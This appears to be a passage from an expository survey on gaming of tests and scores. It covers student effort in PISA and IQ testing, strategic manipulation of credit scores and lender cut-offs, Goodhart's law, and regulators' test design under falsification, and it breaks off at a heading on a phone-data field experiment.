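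Some students give the same answer to every item in a questionnaire, even when the items contradict each other. OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* reports that this was somewhat less common in 2025 than in 2022 or 2018, which suggests that students were paying no less attention than in earlier cycles.

Schleicher also notes that most of the fall in reading had already appeared in PIRLS, a test of 9- and 10-year-olds, before the same generation took PISA. This suggests that reading ability declined. But PIRLS has no stakes for students either, so both results could have fallen because children became less willing to try.

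Pedro wonders whether students now depend more on a task being interesting. Flemish scores in the older PISA subjects have been falling, but Flanders did very well in a new part of the test in which students experiment with interactive models and get feedback. Pedro stresses that the data don't establish this, and that the new tasks may suit skills young people have today.

### How much effort matters for IQ scores

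Psychologists have argued about the same problem in intelligence tests, which are supposed to measure the best a person can do. In *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (2011), Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues combined earlier experiments in which some people were rewarded for good scores. They concluded that rewards raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations, or almost 10 IQ points. If so, many low IQ scores might reflect a lack of interest.

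Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac replied in 2022 with three randomised experiments on a total of 1,201 adults. They estimated that payment raised scores by about 0.17 standard deviations, or 2.5 IQ points. The effect was not statistically significant in any of the experiments, and larger payments did not produce larger gains.

Part of the difference came from fraud. The 2011 analysis included a 1978 study by Stephen Breuning, a psychologist whom a government investigation later found to have fabricated results in other work. The journal retracted the 1978 study in December 2024. Duckworth and colleagues redid their analysis without it and retracted their own paper in 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025), the remaining studies still showed an effect, but there was now strong evidence of publication bias, the tendency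 of journals to favor striking results over dull ones. Correcting for this bias lowered the estimate to 0.16, which was almost the same as Bates and Gignac's and no longer statistically significant. The second half of the 2011 paper, which followed people over time, did not depend on the Breuning data.

Many of the older experiments were also small, and Gignac (2018) points out that the vast majority did not test adults. Adults who volunteer for a paid study may already be trying, whereas schoolchildren who have to take a test may not be. Gneezy and colleagues' estimate for American students, 0.20 to 0.23, is somewhat higher than the one for adults but far below 0.64.

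*Is trying harder enough*, a later study from the same side of the dispute, casts doubt on self-reported effort. In one experiment, 393 adults rated how hard they intended to try before a short reasoning test and how hard they had tried after it. The later ratings correlated with their scores at 0.24, and the earlier ones at only 0.03. People who find a test easy seem to conclude that they tried hard. Falling effort ratings in PISA could therefore partly result from falling scores.

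In a second experiment, half of 500 adults could earn £2 by beating their own earlier score on a puzzle about folded paper. The offer raised the effort they said they would make, but had no detectable effect on their scores. The paper concludes that effort does not raise ability scores, but that is too strong a conclusion from this experiment, because the bonus raised intended effort only a little (a coefficient of 0.18). If raising effort by one standard deviation raised scores by 0.3 standard deviations, the bonus would have raised scores by only about 0.05 standard deviations, which is too little to detect reliably with 500 people.

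### Knowing which question to attempt

A student who tries hard can still waste effort on the wrong question. Caplin and Zhu's *Designing More Informative Tests* (2026) separates skill at solving a task, which it calls execution, from skill at recognising which task is worth attempting. In the model, tasks differ in difficulty and students don't know what order they come in. Students can learn more about the order before starting, but this takes effort.

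Suppose a test has an easy task and a hard task, and students have time for only one. If none of them can solve the hard task, a student's expected score is the chance of choosing the easy task times the chance of solving it.

| Student | Chance of solving the easy task | Chance of picking it | Expected score, order unknown | Expected score, easy task known to be first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at solving | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
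| Good at choosing | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

When the order is unknown, both students have an expected score of 0.6. More tests of the same kind would only make the estimate of that score more precise. Caplin and Zhu prove that even with two tasks, different combinations of the two skills lead to the same expected score. With three tasks, the result also depends on what students believe about the order, because those beliefs can affect which tasks they consider.

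They show that the test's design can recover some of the missing information, because the two skills affect scores differently when the tasks come in a known order than when they come in random order. In the example, a student who knows that the easy task comes first doesn't need to recognise it, so the score measures only solving. A student who gets 0.9 on the ordered test and 0.6 on the random one must have picked the easy task two times out of three. A school could then teach each student the skill they lack. But students have to know that the order is reliable, or they will spend effort checking it.

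Low stakes probably make it harder to judge how well students can recognise which questions are worth attempting. If working this out takes effort, a student with nothing to gain may not bother, and will look bad at it.

### What rewards would change

Gneezy and colleagues' experiment follows the same logic as the ordered test. One score can't separate skill from effort, but a second score, earned with a reward on offer, shows how much students had been holding back. If a reward brings everyone close to full effort, the able student in the first table gets 2, the average one 1.2 and the weak one 0.3, and the ranking is right again. Rewards might not cost much, since paying every student in the 2025 PISA up to $25 would cost at most about $19 million.

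However, a surprise reward works only once, because if students expected one at the next round, they or their schools would have a reason to prepare. Akyol and colleagues think a test without stakes can be better for finding out what students know, because well-off students tend to get more coaching for tests like the SAT. A reward large enough to matter could therefore correct the low scores of unmotivated students but inflate the scores of coached ones.

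Akyol and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Brian Jacob of the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, an American school test. Jacob found that after the test became high-stakes, students answered slightly more questions, and the share of their answers that were correct rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. Some of this gain could come from effort during the test and some from preparation, and the two can be hard to separate.

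Governments also have a reason to urge their students to try harder, because doing so can move a country up the PISA ranking at the expense of others. Each government would therefore want to run its own campaign, even though the ranking would hardly change if they all did. This competition is less wasteful than cramming for college places, because it requires only some extra effort from students in a two-hour test and makes the scores more accurate. But a campaign could easily turn into lessons in how to answer PISA questions.

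The OECD could limit these effects by keeping the main test as it is and paying a small group of students in each country, chosen at random on the day. The difference between paid and unpaid students' scores would give an estimate of how much low effort had reduced that country's average, and few schools would coach everyone for a small chance of payment. The estimate would still be too low wherever students care less about money, and the Shanghai results don't rule that out.

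## Loan cut-offs that applicants can work to meet

Unlike students taking PISA, loan applicants have a lot to gain from a better score, and some know how to get one. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Strategic Screening*, give the example of opening a new credit card, which may raise a credit score for a while without making the holder better able to repay. Lenders know about such tricks and can allow for them when choosing a cut-off.

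### A lender that expects gaming

Hardt and colleagues model this as a game with two moves. The lender publishes its rule, and applicants then decide whether to change their data. Changing the data takes money or effort but doesn't affect whether they will repay. The lender wants to judge people by their original data but sees it only after any changes. If the lender knows how much money or effort each change takes, it can work out who will respond to each possible rule and pick the rule that leads to the fewest mistakes.

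Suppose 100 applicants have credit scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those who start at 60 or more are good borrowers, who will repay. A loan is worth 1 to each applicant and each extra point costs 1/20, so nobody will add more than 20 points. If the lender ignores gaming and sets the cut-off at 60, everyone who starts at 40 or more gets a loan. If it sets the cut-off at 80, an applicant who starts at 60 can add the 20 points needed, but one who starts at 59 would need 21, so all the good borrowers get loans and nobody else does.

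| Cut-off | Who gets a loan | Bad borrowers accepted | Spent by good borrowers | Spent by bad borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 and above | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 70 | 50 and above | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 80 | 60 and above | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Applicants' total effort equals the value of ten loans in every case, but the people making that effort differ. At a cut-off of 80, it comes entirely from good borrowers with scores between 60 and 80. On average, each spends effort worth half the value of the loan to prove something their original score already showed.

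The cut-off of 80 also relies on everyone gaming. If half the applicants don't know how, or think it dishonest, the lender will refuse ten good borrowers, as many mistakes as it would make at 60. At 70 it makes ten mistakes however many people game. In other cases, a higher cut-off can break even when fewer than half of applicants game. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little. Hybrids of the two methods often did well too.

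When a lender uses many pieces of data instead of one score, finding even a nearly optimal rule can be computationally infeasible. Hardt and colleagues have an efficient method for cases where each possible set of data has its own price and changing from one set to another costs the difference, as with the books in the attic.

### What accuracy costs good borrowers

The social burden, the average effort that good borrowers would need to get accepted, is 0 at a cut-off of 60, about 0.06 at 70 and 0.25 at 80. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that any rule more accurate than the one that ignores gaming also has a higher social burden, provided that it always takes more effort to move to data with a higher chance of repayment. They suggest that lenders choose a rule between the one that ignores gaming and the most accurate one. In the example, a cut-off of 70 gives the lender half the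 possible gain in accuracy with a quarter of the burden at 80.

A lender that minds both kinds of mistake equally also doesn't need to commit to a cut-off of 70, because it has no reason to change it after seeing the scores. The applicants who end up with exactly 70 started between 50 and 70, and half of them are good borrowers. The same is true of every cut-off from 70 to 80. At 60, the applicants who gamed their way to the cut-off are all bad borrowers, so the lender would want to raise it. Milli and colleagues also suggest that a lender might raise its cut-off gradually, because applicants take time to learn how to game a new rule.

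Social burden leaves out what bad borrowers spend, so it is 0 at a cut-off of 60, even though applicants waste as much there as at 80. Milli and colleagues argue that this omission is justified because a loan can harm someone who will default on it, so making loans easier to get may not help such borrowers.

Accuracy and burden may be less closely related when lenders use many kinds of data. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) reports that, in experiments on real data, burden tended to be highest for moderately accurate models and lower for the most accurate ones. Models with similar accuracy also imposed very different burdens, so a lender could sometimes reduce the burden on applicants with little or no loss of accuracy.

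But a lender has no reason to look for the less burdensome model. Qian and Yu construct a hiring example in which a rule that is best for the employer makes applicants spend nearly the whole value of the jobs on effort. Ranking them by credentials alone would have selected the same people without that effort.

### Applicants with higher costs

Now suppose a second group of 100 applicants has the same spread of scores, but each point costs them twice as much. They will raise their scores by at most 10 points. The ideal cut-off is 70 for this high-cost group and 80 for the low-cost group.

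| Cut-off | Low-cost group: bad borrowers accepted | High-cost group: good borrowers refused | Social burden, low-cost | Social burden, high-cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 75 | 5 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 80 | 0 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With a cut-off of 80, the lender refuses the high-cost group's good borrowers with scores between 60 and 70. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) shows that when a lender using a single cut-off makes mistakes, it always accepts some bad borrowers who can easily game their scores, refuses some good ones who can't, or does both.

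The lender makes ten mistakes in total at any cut-off from 70 to 80, so it has no preference within that range if it minds both kinds of mistake equally. This depends on evenly spread scores, a constant cost per point and groups of equal size. If the cost per point rises with the score, Hu and colleagues find that the lender does best at the upper end of the range, where every mistake is the rejection of a good borrower from the high-cost group. A lender would also prefer the upper end if it loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan.

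The lender would also choose the low-cost group's ideal cut-off if the high-cost group were a minority, since that cut-off would then lead to fewer mistakes overall. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, describe a minority as disadvantaged in such cases whether its costs are higher or lower than the majority's, because the lender judges its members less accurately. But if the minority has the lower costs, the lender's mistakes about its members are loans to people who shouldn't get them, and many of those people would be glad to get the loan.

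With separate cut-offs of 70 and 80, the lender would make no mistakes, and the high-cost group's burden would be 0.13, against 0.25 for the other group. People with high gaming costs benefit when the lender knows about those costs, because they can show that they qualify with fewer extra points. However, Hu and colleagues point out that lenders can rarely set different rules for different groups, especially legally protected ones.

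Groups can also face unequal burdens when raising a score is equally hard for each of them. Milli and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, with records of who later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so they would need more extra points on average to meet any single cut-off. This gap grows as the cut-off rises, so lenders would widen it if they raised their typical cut-off for the best rates, 58, to guard against gaming.

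The data measure the difference in scores but not the burden itself. Nobody had measured what raising a score costs a borrower, so Milli and colleagues assumed a constant cost per point and tried a range of values. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) uses similar data to show that rules satisfying the usual tests of fairness, such as approving the same share of each group, can still leave Black applicants with the larger burden. It therefore proposes designing rules with a limit on the burden gap.

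### Subsidies that backfire

One remedy is to help the people with higher costs. Suppose the lender has set its cut-off at 70 and now offers to pay half of the high-cost group's expenses. Each point then costs everyone 1/20, and the lender can select perfectly by raising the cut-off to 80.

The high-cost group's good borrowers still get their loans, but they pay more for them. A borrower with a score of 65 used to buy 5 points at 1/10 each, for 0.5, and now buys 15 points at 1/20 each, for 0.75. One with a score of 75 used to pay nothing and now pays 0.25. In the low-cost group, applicants between 50 and 60 lose their loans, and those between 60 and 80 have to buy more points. Nobody in either group gains. The lender avoids ten bad loans but spends the value of ten loans on subsidies, so it will make the offer only if it cares more about avoiding those bad loans than about that much money.

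If the cut-off had been 80 from the start, the same subsidy would have helped the high-cost group's good borrowers. Those with scores between 60 and 70 would have got loans, and those between 70 and 80 would have paid half as much to reach the cut-off. So the subsidy's effect depends on whether the lender raises the cut-off in response.

Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen when the lender chooses both the subsidy and the cut-off in its own interest. In one of their examples, good borrowers have scores of at least 40 in the low-cost group and 30 in the high-cost group. Without a subsidy, the cut-off is 39.8 and the lender makes no mistakes about the high-cost group. With a subsidy, the lender pays 44% of that group's costs, raises the cut-off to 54.6, and refuses the group's good borrowers with scores between 30 and 34.8. Those who still get loans spend more than they would without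 the subsidy. An applicant with a score of 35 spends 0.47 without the subsidy and 0.99 with it, which is almost the whole value of the loan.

They say a conscientious lender can avoid this by classifying people as it did before it offered the subsidy. That is difficult with a single cut-off. If the lender in the running example kept its cut-off at 70 and paid half the high-cost group's expenses, it would also start lending to that group's bad borrowers between 50 and 60.

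### A chance of a loan

The lender can instead remove the incentive to game the score. Suppose the chance of a loan is 0 up to a score of 50, then rises by 1/20 with every point, reaching 1 at 70. For a low-cost applicant, the benefit of an extra point exactly equals its cost, so nobody works to raise their score. In Beyhaghi and colleagues' model, the school's menu used a similar linear rise to keep weak applicants from working, but the school still needed strong applicants to work, whereas the lender doesn't need anyone to.

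A lender using a lottery can expect to accept 2.5 bad borrowers and refuse 2.5 good ones in one group of 100 low-cost applicants. A cut-off of 80 leads to no mistakes, but good borrowers spend the value of ten loans to meet it. Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus what qualified people actually spend. If each mistake counts as much as the value of one loan, the lottery loses the value of five loans and the cut-off loses the value of ten.

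They prove that, under fairly mild conditions on costs, at least one of the most efficient rules is a rule that nobody responds to. The proof takes any efficient rule and directly gives each applicant the payoff they would have reached by gaming it. The result holds only if the costs of qualified people count in full. In the example, the cut-off of 80 beats the lottery if those costs count for less than half their full weight.

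The lottery looks even better with two groups. High-cost applicants have no reason to buy points either, so the lender expects five mistakes in each group. The total of ten is the same as with any cut-off from 70 to 80, but now the groups have equal chances and nobody spends anything. A lender mainly worried about defaults could move the line up the scale, but it would then refuse more good borrowers.

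Banks have good reasons not to do this. Once nobody games their score, the lender can trust the scores and would do better to accept everyone above 60, so it needs to be able to commit to not doing so. Braverman and Garg also note that the law may require identical applicants to get identical answers. Applicants can also try more than one bank. Someone with a score of 60 has a 50% chance at one lender but an 88% chance of at least one acceptance from three, so the lenders would have to coordinate their odds.

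As an alternative, Braverman and Garg propose making the score noisier, for example by restricting what information lenders can see. They give examples in which a cut-off on a noisy score is more accurate than one on an exact score, and equally accurate for two groups with different costs. A regulator could enforce a limit on information more easily than a lottery, because lenders can't use information they never received.

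*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) makes lotteries more practical by letting the decision-maker publish several rules and draw one at random for each decision. On three datasets, an even mixture of two rules beat the best single rule when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard. The paper also shows that this protection lasts when applicants pool what they learn from past decisions, whereas applicants gradually learn a fixed rule that is kept secret.

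*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) defends randomised cut-offs on fairness grounds. Under a fixed cut-off, one of two nearly identical people may have to work for an approval that the other gets without effort, because their scores fall on opposite sides of the line. But a randomised cut-off can also give two identical people different decisions, which applicants may find harder to accept.

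### When the work makes better borrowers

All of this assumes that effort changes a borrower's score without changing their risk of default. But someone who raises their score by paying off debts may become a safer customer. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a rule can get people to put effort into something useful.

Their main example is a teacher who grades a test and homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of preparing to cheat adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework. If only the test counts, students will cheat. If both count equally, studying earns 4 points an hour and either kind of cheating earns 3, so students will study, even though cheating raises each individual mark faster.

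If studying added only 1 point to each mark, no grading scheme would get students to study. A student could replace an hour of studying with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same marks, and use the remaining 20 minutes to raise them further. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. If any rule that rewards higher marks can get students to study, a weighted sum of the marks can too.

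By the same logic, a lender should weight several items that prudent behaviour improves together but tricks can improve only one at a time. To set the weights, it has to know how much each kind of effort raises each item. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to pass-fail decisions and to applicants who don't fully understand the rule or how the items in their data affect one another.

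If effort really improves applicants and the lender only wants borrowers who will repay, the lender makes no mistakes with a cut-off of 60, because applicants between 40 and 60 raise their scores to 60 and become good borrowers. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) proves a similar result for several criteria. When people really improve, testing all the criteria together at their true levels is ideal whatever the costs.

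The answer changes if the lender also cares how good its borrowers are. In *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* (Augias and Perez-Richet, 2023), the selector gains more from people with higher final levels. Suppose the lender's gain from each borrower is their final score minus 60. It gains 8 per applicant with a cut-off of 60 and 10 with a cut-off of 80, the most possible with any cut-off. The lender now gives up some acceptable borrowers to make others improve more.

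A cut-off gives people already above it no reason to improve. A lottery can give some of them a reason, but it can still reduce the lender's gain. Suppose the lender offers a 75% chance of a loan at a score of 75 and a certain loan at 85. Applicants between 80 and 85 now work their way up to 85. But the lender turns away a quarter of those who started between 60 and 80, and many of them improve less than before. Its gain falls to about 8.5.

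Augias and Perez-Richet prove that a pass-fail cut-off is best under certain conditions. The main one is that the number of applicants must not increase with their initial level across the range that matters, so that the lender has at least as many people to lose near the bottom of that range as to motivate near the top. They also assume that the cost of improving rises with the square of the improvement. If applicants are concentrated near the top, the theorem does not guarantee that a cut-off is best.

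A planner who also counts applicants' welfare would still use a cut-off, but a lower one. In the example, if the planner values a loan as much as 10 points of borrower quality, the best cut-off is 70 instead of 80. This resembles Milli and colleagues' advice, although the effort here isn't wasted.

In this model, the lender raises its standard when improvement becomes easier for everyone. Applicants far below the cut-off still gain, but those just below it lose because the higher standard affects them more.

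*To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) models a narrower subsidy. The lender can tell rejected applicants which real changes would get them accepted, and the subsidy makes those changes cheaper without making gaming cheaper. As the subsidy rises, the social cost to each group and the gap between the groups both fall towards zero. Hu and colleagues' subsidy paid for gaming, so it gave the lender a reason to raise its cut-off. To use the narrower subsidy, a lender has to be able to distinguish real changes from gaming, but it may see only the score.

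### Several checks in a row

Lenders often check several things, and whether they run the checks together or one after the other affects how much effort it takes to pass them. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, an applicant has two characteristics, both initially 0, and effort is the straight-line distance the applicant moves. One check requires four times the second characteristic minus three times the first to be at least 1, and the other requires the first characteristic to be at least 1. To pass both checks at once, the applicant has to raise both characteristics to 1, which takes 1.41 units of effort. If the checks come one after the other, the applicant can raise the second characteristic to 0.25, pass the first check, and then raise the first characteristic to 1. This takes 1.25 units in total, but the applicant would no longer pass the first check.

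Banks also adjust their finances to look better to their own regulators. *Testing under Strategic Manipulation* (Qiu and Shan, 2026) describes European banks that report one safety ratio monthly and another quarterly. Some reduced their liquid assets before the end of the quarter to improve the quarterly ratio, then rebuilt them. The European Central Bank responded by raising the requirements for selected banks.

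Applying the same checks one after another, instead of all at once, lets more unqualified people through, but it also means qualified people need less effort to pass. Qiu and Shan find that a selector who must never accept anyone unqualified should apply checks stricter than its real criteria, in a fixed order that it announces. The selector can do better if applicants can first say something about themselves, even if nobody can verify it. It then offers two sequences, neither of which an unqualified applicant will find worth gaming, and every qualified applicant can pass at least one of them.

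Letting applicants choose the order of the checks reduces the effort for some qualified people, but unqualified people can benefit from the choice too, so the selector may have to make the checks stricter. Whether applicants are better off depends on how many of them were close to passing.

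## Credit files, search rankings and differences in gaming ability

The lenders in the previous section knew how much effort an extra point took for each group of applicants, so they could raise their cut-offs to match. In practice, some people can improve a credit file much more easily than others, and a lender can't see who they are. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2024) describes a consumer who raises a credit score by spreading spending over several cards, which lowers the share of each credit limit in use. Ball also quotes Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's, who suspected in 2017 that scores no longer meant what they used to because people were working so hard to raise them.

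### Two traits in one score

Suppose two borrowers have a credit score of 700. One would have scored 700 without gaming the system, while the other would have scored 640 but knew how to add 60 points. The bank would like to charge them different interest rates, but it cannot tell them apart by their scores.

If every borrower gamed their credit score up by 60 points, the bank could subtract 60 from each score and know as much as if nobody had gamed. Ball proves that, in general, if everyone is equally good at gaming, everyone inflates their data by the same amount, and whoever uses the data can subtract that amount. So the harm to accuracy comes from differences in gaming ability, which may depend on expertise, money, spare time or, for a cover letter, access to an AI writing tool.

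The counter-case applies best to decisions that rise smoothly with the score, such as a credit limit or a place in a ranking. It can fail when scores have a ceiling, because many people may get full marks and become impossible to tell apart. It can also fail when the decision is a plain yes or no, because people below the cutoff then have a reason to raise their scores by a lot.

Economists often discuss gaming under the name Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a regularity in the data tends to break down when someone tries to use it for control. People now usually state the law as a warning that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Frankel and Kartik model this breakdown, which lets us calculate how much of the regularity survives.

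Each agent has a natural level η, which the principal wants to know, and a gaming ability γ. The principal announces a rule

y = β × x + a constant

where x is the observed score, y is what the agent gets, and β is the *sensitivity* of the decision to the score. Raising a score by b points costs the agent b²/(2mγ), where m describes how easy the data are to manipulate. An extra point brings the agent β and costs b/(mγ), so the agent stops at b = mβγ. The principal therefore sees

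x = η + mβγ.

If β is 0, nobody games and the score equals the natural level. The more the principal relies on the score, the more of the score comes from gaming.

### Higher stakes and more observers

The stakes can also be represented by m, because doubling the value of y to every agent has the same effect on the score as halving the cost of gaming. Suppose natural level and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The variance of the scores is then 1 + m²β², with 1 coming from natural levels and m²β² from gaming.

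A principal who takes the scores as they come will set β at the value that predicts natural levels best, which is the share of the variance that comes from natural levels. This gives the equation β = 1/(1 + m²β²), and its solutions for three levels of stakes are:

| Stakes, m | Best β given the data | Variation due to natural levels | Variation due to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 68% | 32% |
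| 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 20% | 80% |

At stakes of 10, the principal gives the score little weight, but the prize is so valuable that people game more than before. A very high score is now mostly a sign of gaming ability.

Frankel and Kartik (2019) show in *Muddled Information* that this result doesn't depend on the convenient numbers. As the stakes rise, or as data become easier to manipulate, scores reveal more about gaming ability and less about the natural level. A principal who wanted to find people who are good at gaming, for example to hire search engine consultants, would benefit from higher stakes.

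They also point out that showing a score to more people can make it less useful to those who already had it. Suppose a bank is the only user of a credit score, the stakes are 2, and the bank's average squared error is 0.5. Then landlords, insurers and employers start using the score, which makes a good one five times as valuable. The bank's error rises to 0.8, though its only change is to trust the score less. The new users are better off, since their error was 1 without the score, but they don't compensate the bank for its loss of accuracy.

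### Why a principal should underuse the data

If the stakes are 1 and the constant in each rule removes the average amount of gaming, the principal's error is (1 − β)² + β⁴. Frankel and Kartik split this error into the part that remains even if the principal uses the scores as well as possible and the part that comes from using them less well.

| Rule | β | Error left in the scores | Error from how they are used | Total |
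|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the scores | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best rule with commitment | 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| Best rule for the data it produces | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Take the scores at face value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A principal who studied scores before they counted for anything would find that they matched natural levels perfectly, and would set β at 1. This works no better than ignoring the scores. After seeing the gamed scores, the principal would re-estimate β at 0.5. People would then game less, so the next estimate would be 0.8, followed by 0.61 and 0.73. The estimates eventually settle at 0.68, where re-estimating β from the scores it produces gives the same value.

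The estimates don't always settle. If the standard deviation of gaming ability were 3 instead of 1, they would end up alternating between 0.87 and 0.13, with errors of 5.2 and 0.76. Committing to a β of one third would give an error of 0.56 every time.

Even when the process settles, the principal can do better by choosing a flatter rule, one with a lower β. Lowering β from 0.68 to 0.66 discourages some gaming, which reduces the error left in the scores by 0.014. The principal then relies on the scores slightly too little, but this adds only 0.002 to the error, because small deviations from the best use of the data have little effect. Each further reduction in β removes less error and adds more, until the two effects balance at 0.59.

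A flatter rule also reduces the agents' total effort. The average amount they spend on gaming is proportional to β², so lowering β from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces it by about a quarter. The same change reduces the error by 9%.

Raising β from the flatter rule's 0.59 to 0.74 would increase the error from 0.289 to 0.37 once borrowers had adjusted to the new rule. An analyst at the bank who tested the change on the applications already on file would instead find that it cut the error to 0.258, because people game so little under the flatter rule that a β of 0.74 fits their scores best.

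### Who can keep to a flatter rule

Website owners tailor their pages to Google's ranking rule, so the rule determines how much they game it. Frankel and Kartik conclude that Google should give less weight to easily manipulated page elements than the current data would justify. They give similar advice to Amazon about product reviews.

A small lender is in a different position because its own rule barely affects how hard borrowers try. If all other lenders use 0.59, it can use 0.74 and price its loans more accurately. Every bank has the same reason to deviate, so the market ends up at 0.68. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government could improve on this outcome, and that collusion might too. They expect the same problem among colleges that use test scores, so stronger competition between colleges could make admissions less accurate.

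How much commitment is worth depends on who is good at gaming. Among students, natural level and gaming ability probably go together, since well-off families can pay for better schools and for test preparation. Among online sellers, the ones who buy fake reviews may also be the ones who cut corners on their products. With stakes of 1 and equal variances, the errors are:

| Correlation between natural level and gaming ability | Best rule for its own data | Best rule with commitment |
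|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.151 | 0.145 |

So a platform full of dishonest sellers has much more to gain from a flatter rule than a college has.

The advice reverses if the principal values gaming ability enough. In the example, a college should commit to a steeper rule than the data justify if the ability to study for a test makes up more than about 38% of what it values. The same could apply to an employer who values the work that goes into the score. A government that cares about wasted effort should use an even flatter rule. Frankel and Kartik consider only rules in which the decision rises in a straight line with the score, and they say that more complicated rules can typically do better.

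### Leaving the weights to a scoring company

American lenders rarely calculate credit scores themselves, and most buy them from FICO, which has about 90% of the market, according to Ball. Ball models a company like this, which sees a borrower's data, commits to a formula and gives lenders only the resulting score. Lenders decide how to use the score, but the company can keep them from seeing which parts of it are easy to game.

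Suppose creditworthiness is the sum of two unrelated items, card use and length of credit history, each with a variance of 1. Borrowers can game their card use, with the same stakes and differences in ability as before, but can't change the length of their history.

| Arrangement | Weight on card use | Weight on history | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders see both items | 0.68 | 1 | 0.318 |
| Lenders see only the best score | 0.62 | 1.08 | 0.299 |
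| Lenders commit to a rule | 0.59 | 1 | 0.289 |

The company deters gaming by giving card use less weight than the data justify, but it also has to give history too much weight. With weights of 0.62 on card use and 1 on history, differences in creditworthiness would be about 6% larger than differences in scores. Lenders would notice and stretch the scores to correct for this, so borrowers would gain more from gaming card use. The extra weight on history makes the scores right on average, so lenders can take them at face value.

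Ball finds this pattern more generally. The best score underweights some items and overweights others. An item loses more weight if people differ more in their ability to game it, and if its natural level is more informative. A scoring company therefore gets lenders part of the way to a commitment they couldn't make themselves, about two thirds of the way in this example. But a lender who also bought the full credit file could work out how much of the score came from card use, and would use that information.

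Ball shows that adding randomness can't improve a linear score of this kind, whereas lotteries improved several of the yes-or-no decisions in earlier sections.

### Tests that approve some who should fail

Car manufacturers have used software that recognises an emissions test and temporarily cleans up the exhaust. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) ask how a regulator should design a test when a manufacturer can secretly falsify its inputs. In their model, gaming costs are the same for everyone with the same true level, and the regulator knows them, so there are no hidden differences in gaming ability. The tests can still lose information, because the regulator has to approve or reject.

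Suppose 1,000 car models have true readings spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the law allows readings of 0 or higher. Approval is worth 1 to the manufacturer, and faking an improvement costs 0.8 per unit. With a pass mark of 0, cheating is profitable for all 500 illegal models, so they all pass. With a pass mark of 1, the strictest possible, cheating is still profitable for models with true readings of at least −0.25, so all the legal models pass, along with 125 illegal ones.

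The regulator can do better by giving lower readings a chance too. It approves every model that reads 1 and approves a model with a lower reading r with probability

1 − 0.8 × (1 − r)

or never, if this is negative. A reading of 0 earns a 20% chance and a reading of −0.25 earns none. For any manufacturer that might have cheated, faking the way up to 1 now raises the chance of approval by exactly as much as it costs. If makers of illegal cars then leave their readings alone, which the regulator could ensure by changing the odds by a hair, about 12 of the 125 illegal models get through instead of all of them.

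All legal models still have to pass, so their manufacturers need to fake a reading of 1. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" because it lets the regulator guarantee approval only at a reading that makers of illegal cars don't try to reach. No manufacturer is worse off than with a pass mark of 1, because each was already spending the amount that makes the two options equal. But makers of legal cars now do all the cheating, spending an average of 0.4 each, or 40% of the value of approval. It is hard to imagine a regulator announcing such a policy, although the logic is easier to accept if "falsifying" means something like over-preparing for an inspection.

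The best test depends on how much falsifying costs. If it cost 2 per unit, a pass mark of 0.5 would separate legal from illegal cars perfectly, just as the cut-off of 80 separated borrowers when everyone's gaming costs were equal. If it costs very little, the regulator may have to reject even some models with perfect readings, because guaranteed approval would tempt too many manufacturers to cheat. Perez-Richet and Skreta also consider tests that can detect falsification. The regulator can then give a result less weight the more it has been falsified, which requires more grades than pass and fail. Detection helps most when falsifying costs little, and when it costs nothing, the regulator can learn nothing useful without detection.

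In a later paper, *Score-based mechanisms* (2024), Perez-Richet and Skreta allow for hidden differences in gaming ability as well. Their examples include families who give false addresses to get into a good school, and doctors who escalate a patient's treatment to move the patient up an organ waiting list. An institution could ask people to report their circumstances as well as submit a score, and base approval on both. The paper finds that in several leading cases, the best approval rule depends only on the score.

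Employers can test a new worker over time by keeping them on probation. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who decides at each moment whether to hire, fire or keep testing, while a bad worker can see the test and work to fake good results. An employer who can't commit to future decisions has to limit how intensively it tests, or faking becomes worthwhile. Its tests then usually produce only one kind of news, either passes that lead to hiring or failures that lead to firing. An employer who could commit would use the same test throughout, even when it was nearly certain whether the worker was good.

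### A field experiment with phone data

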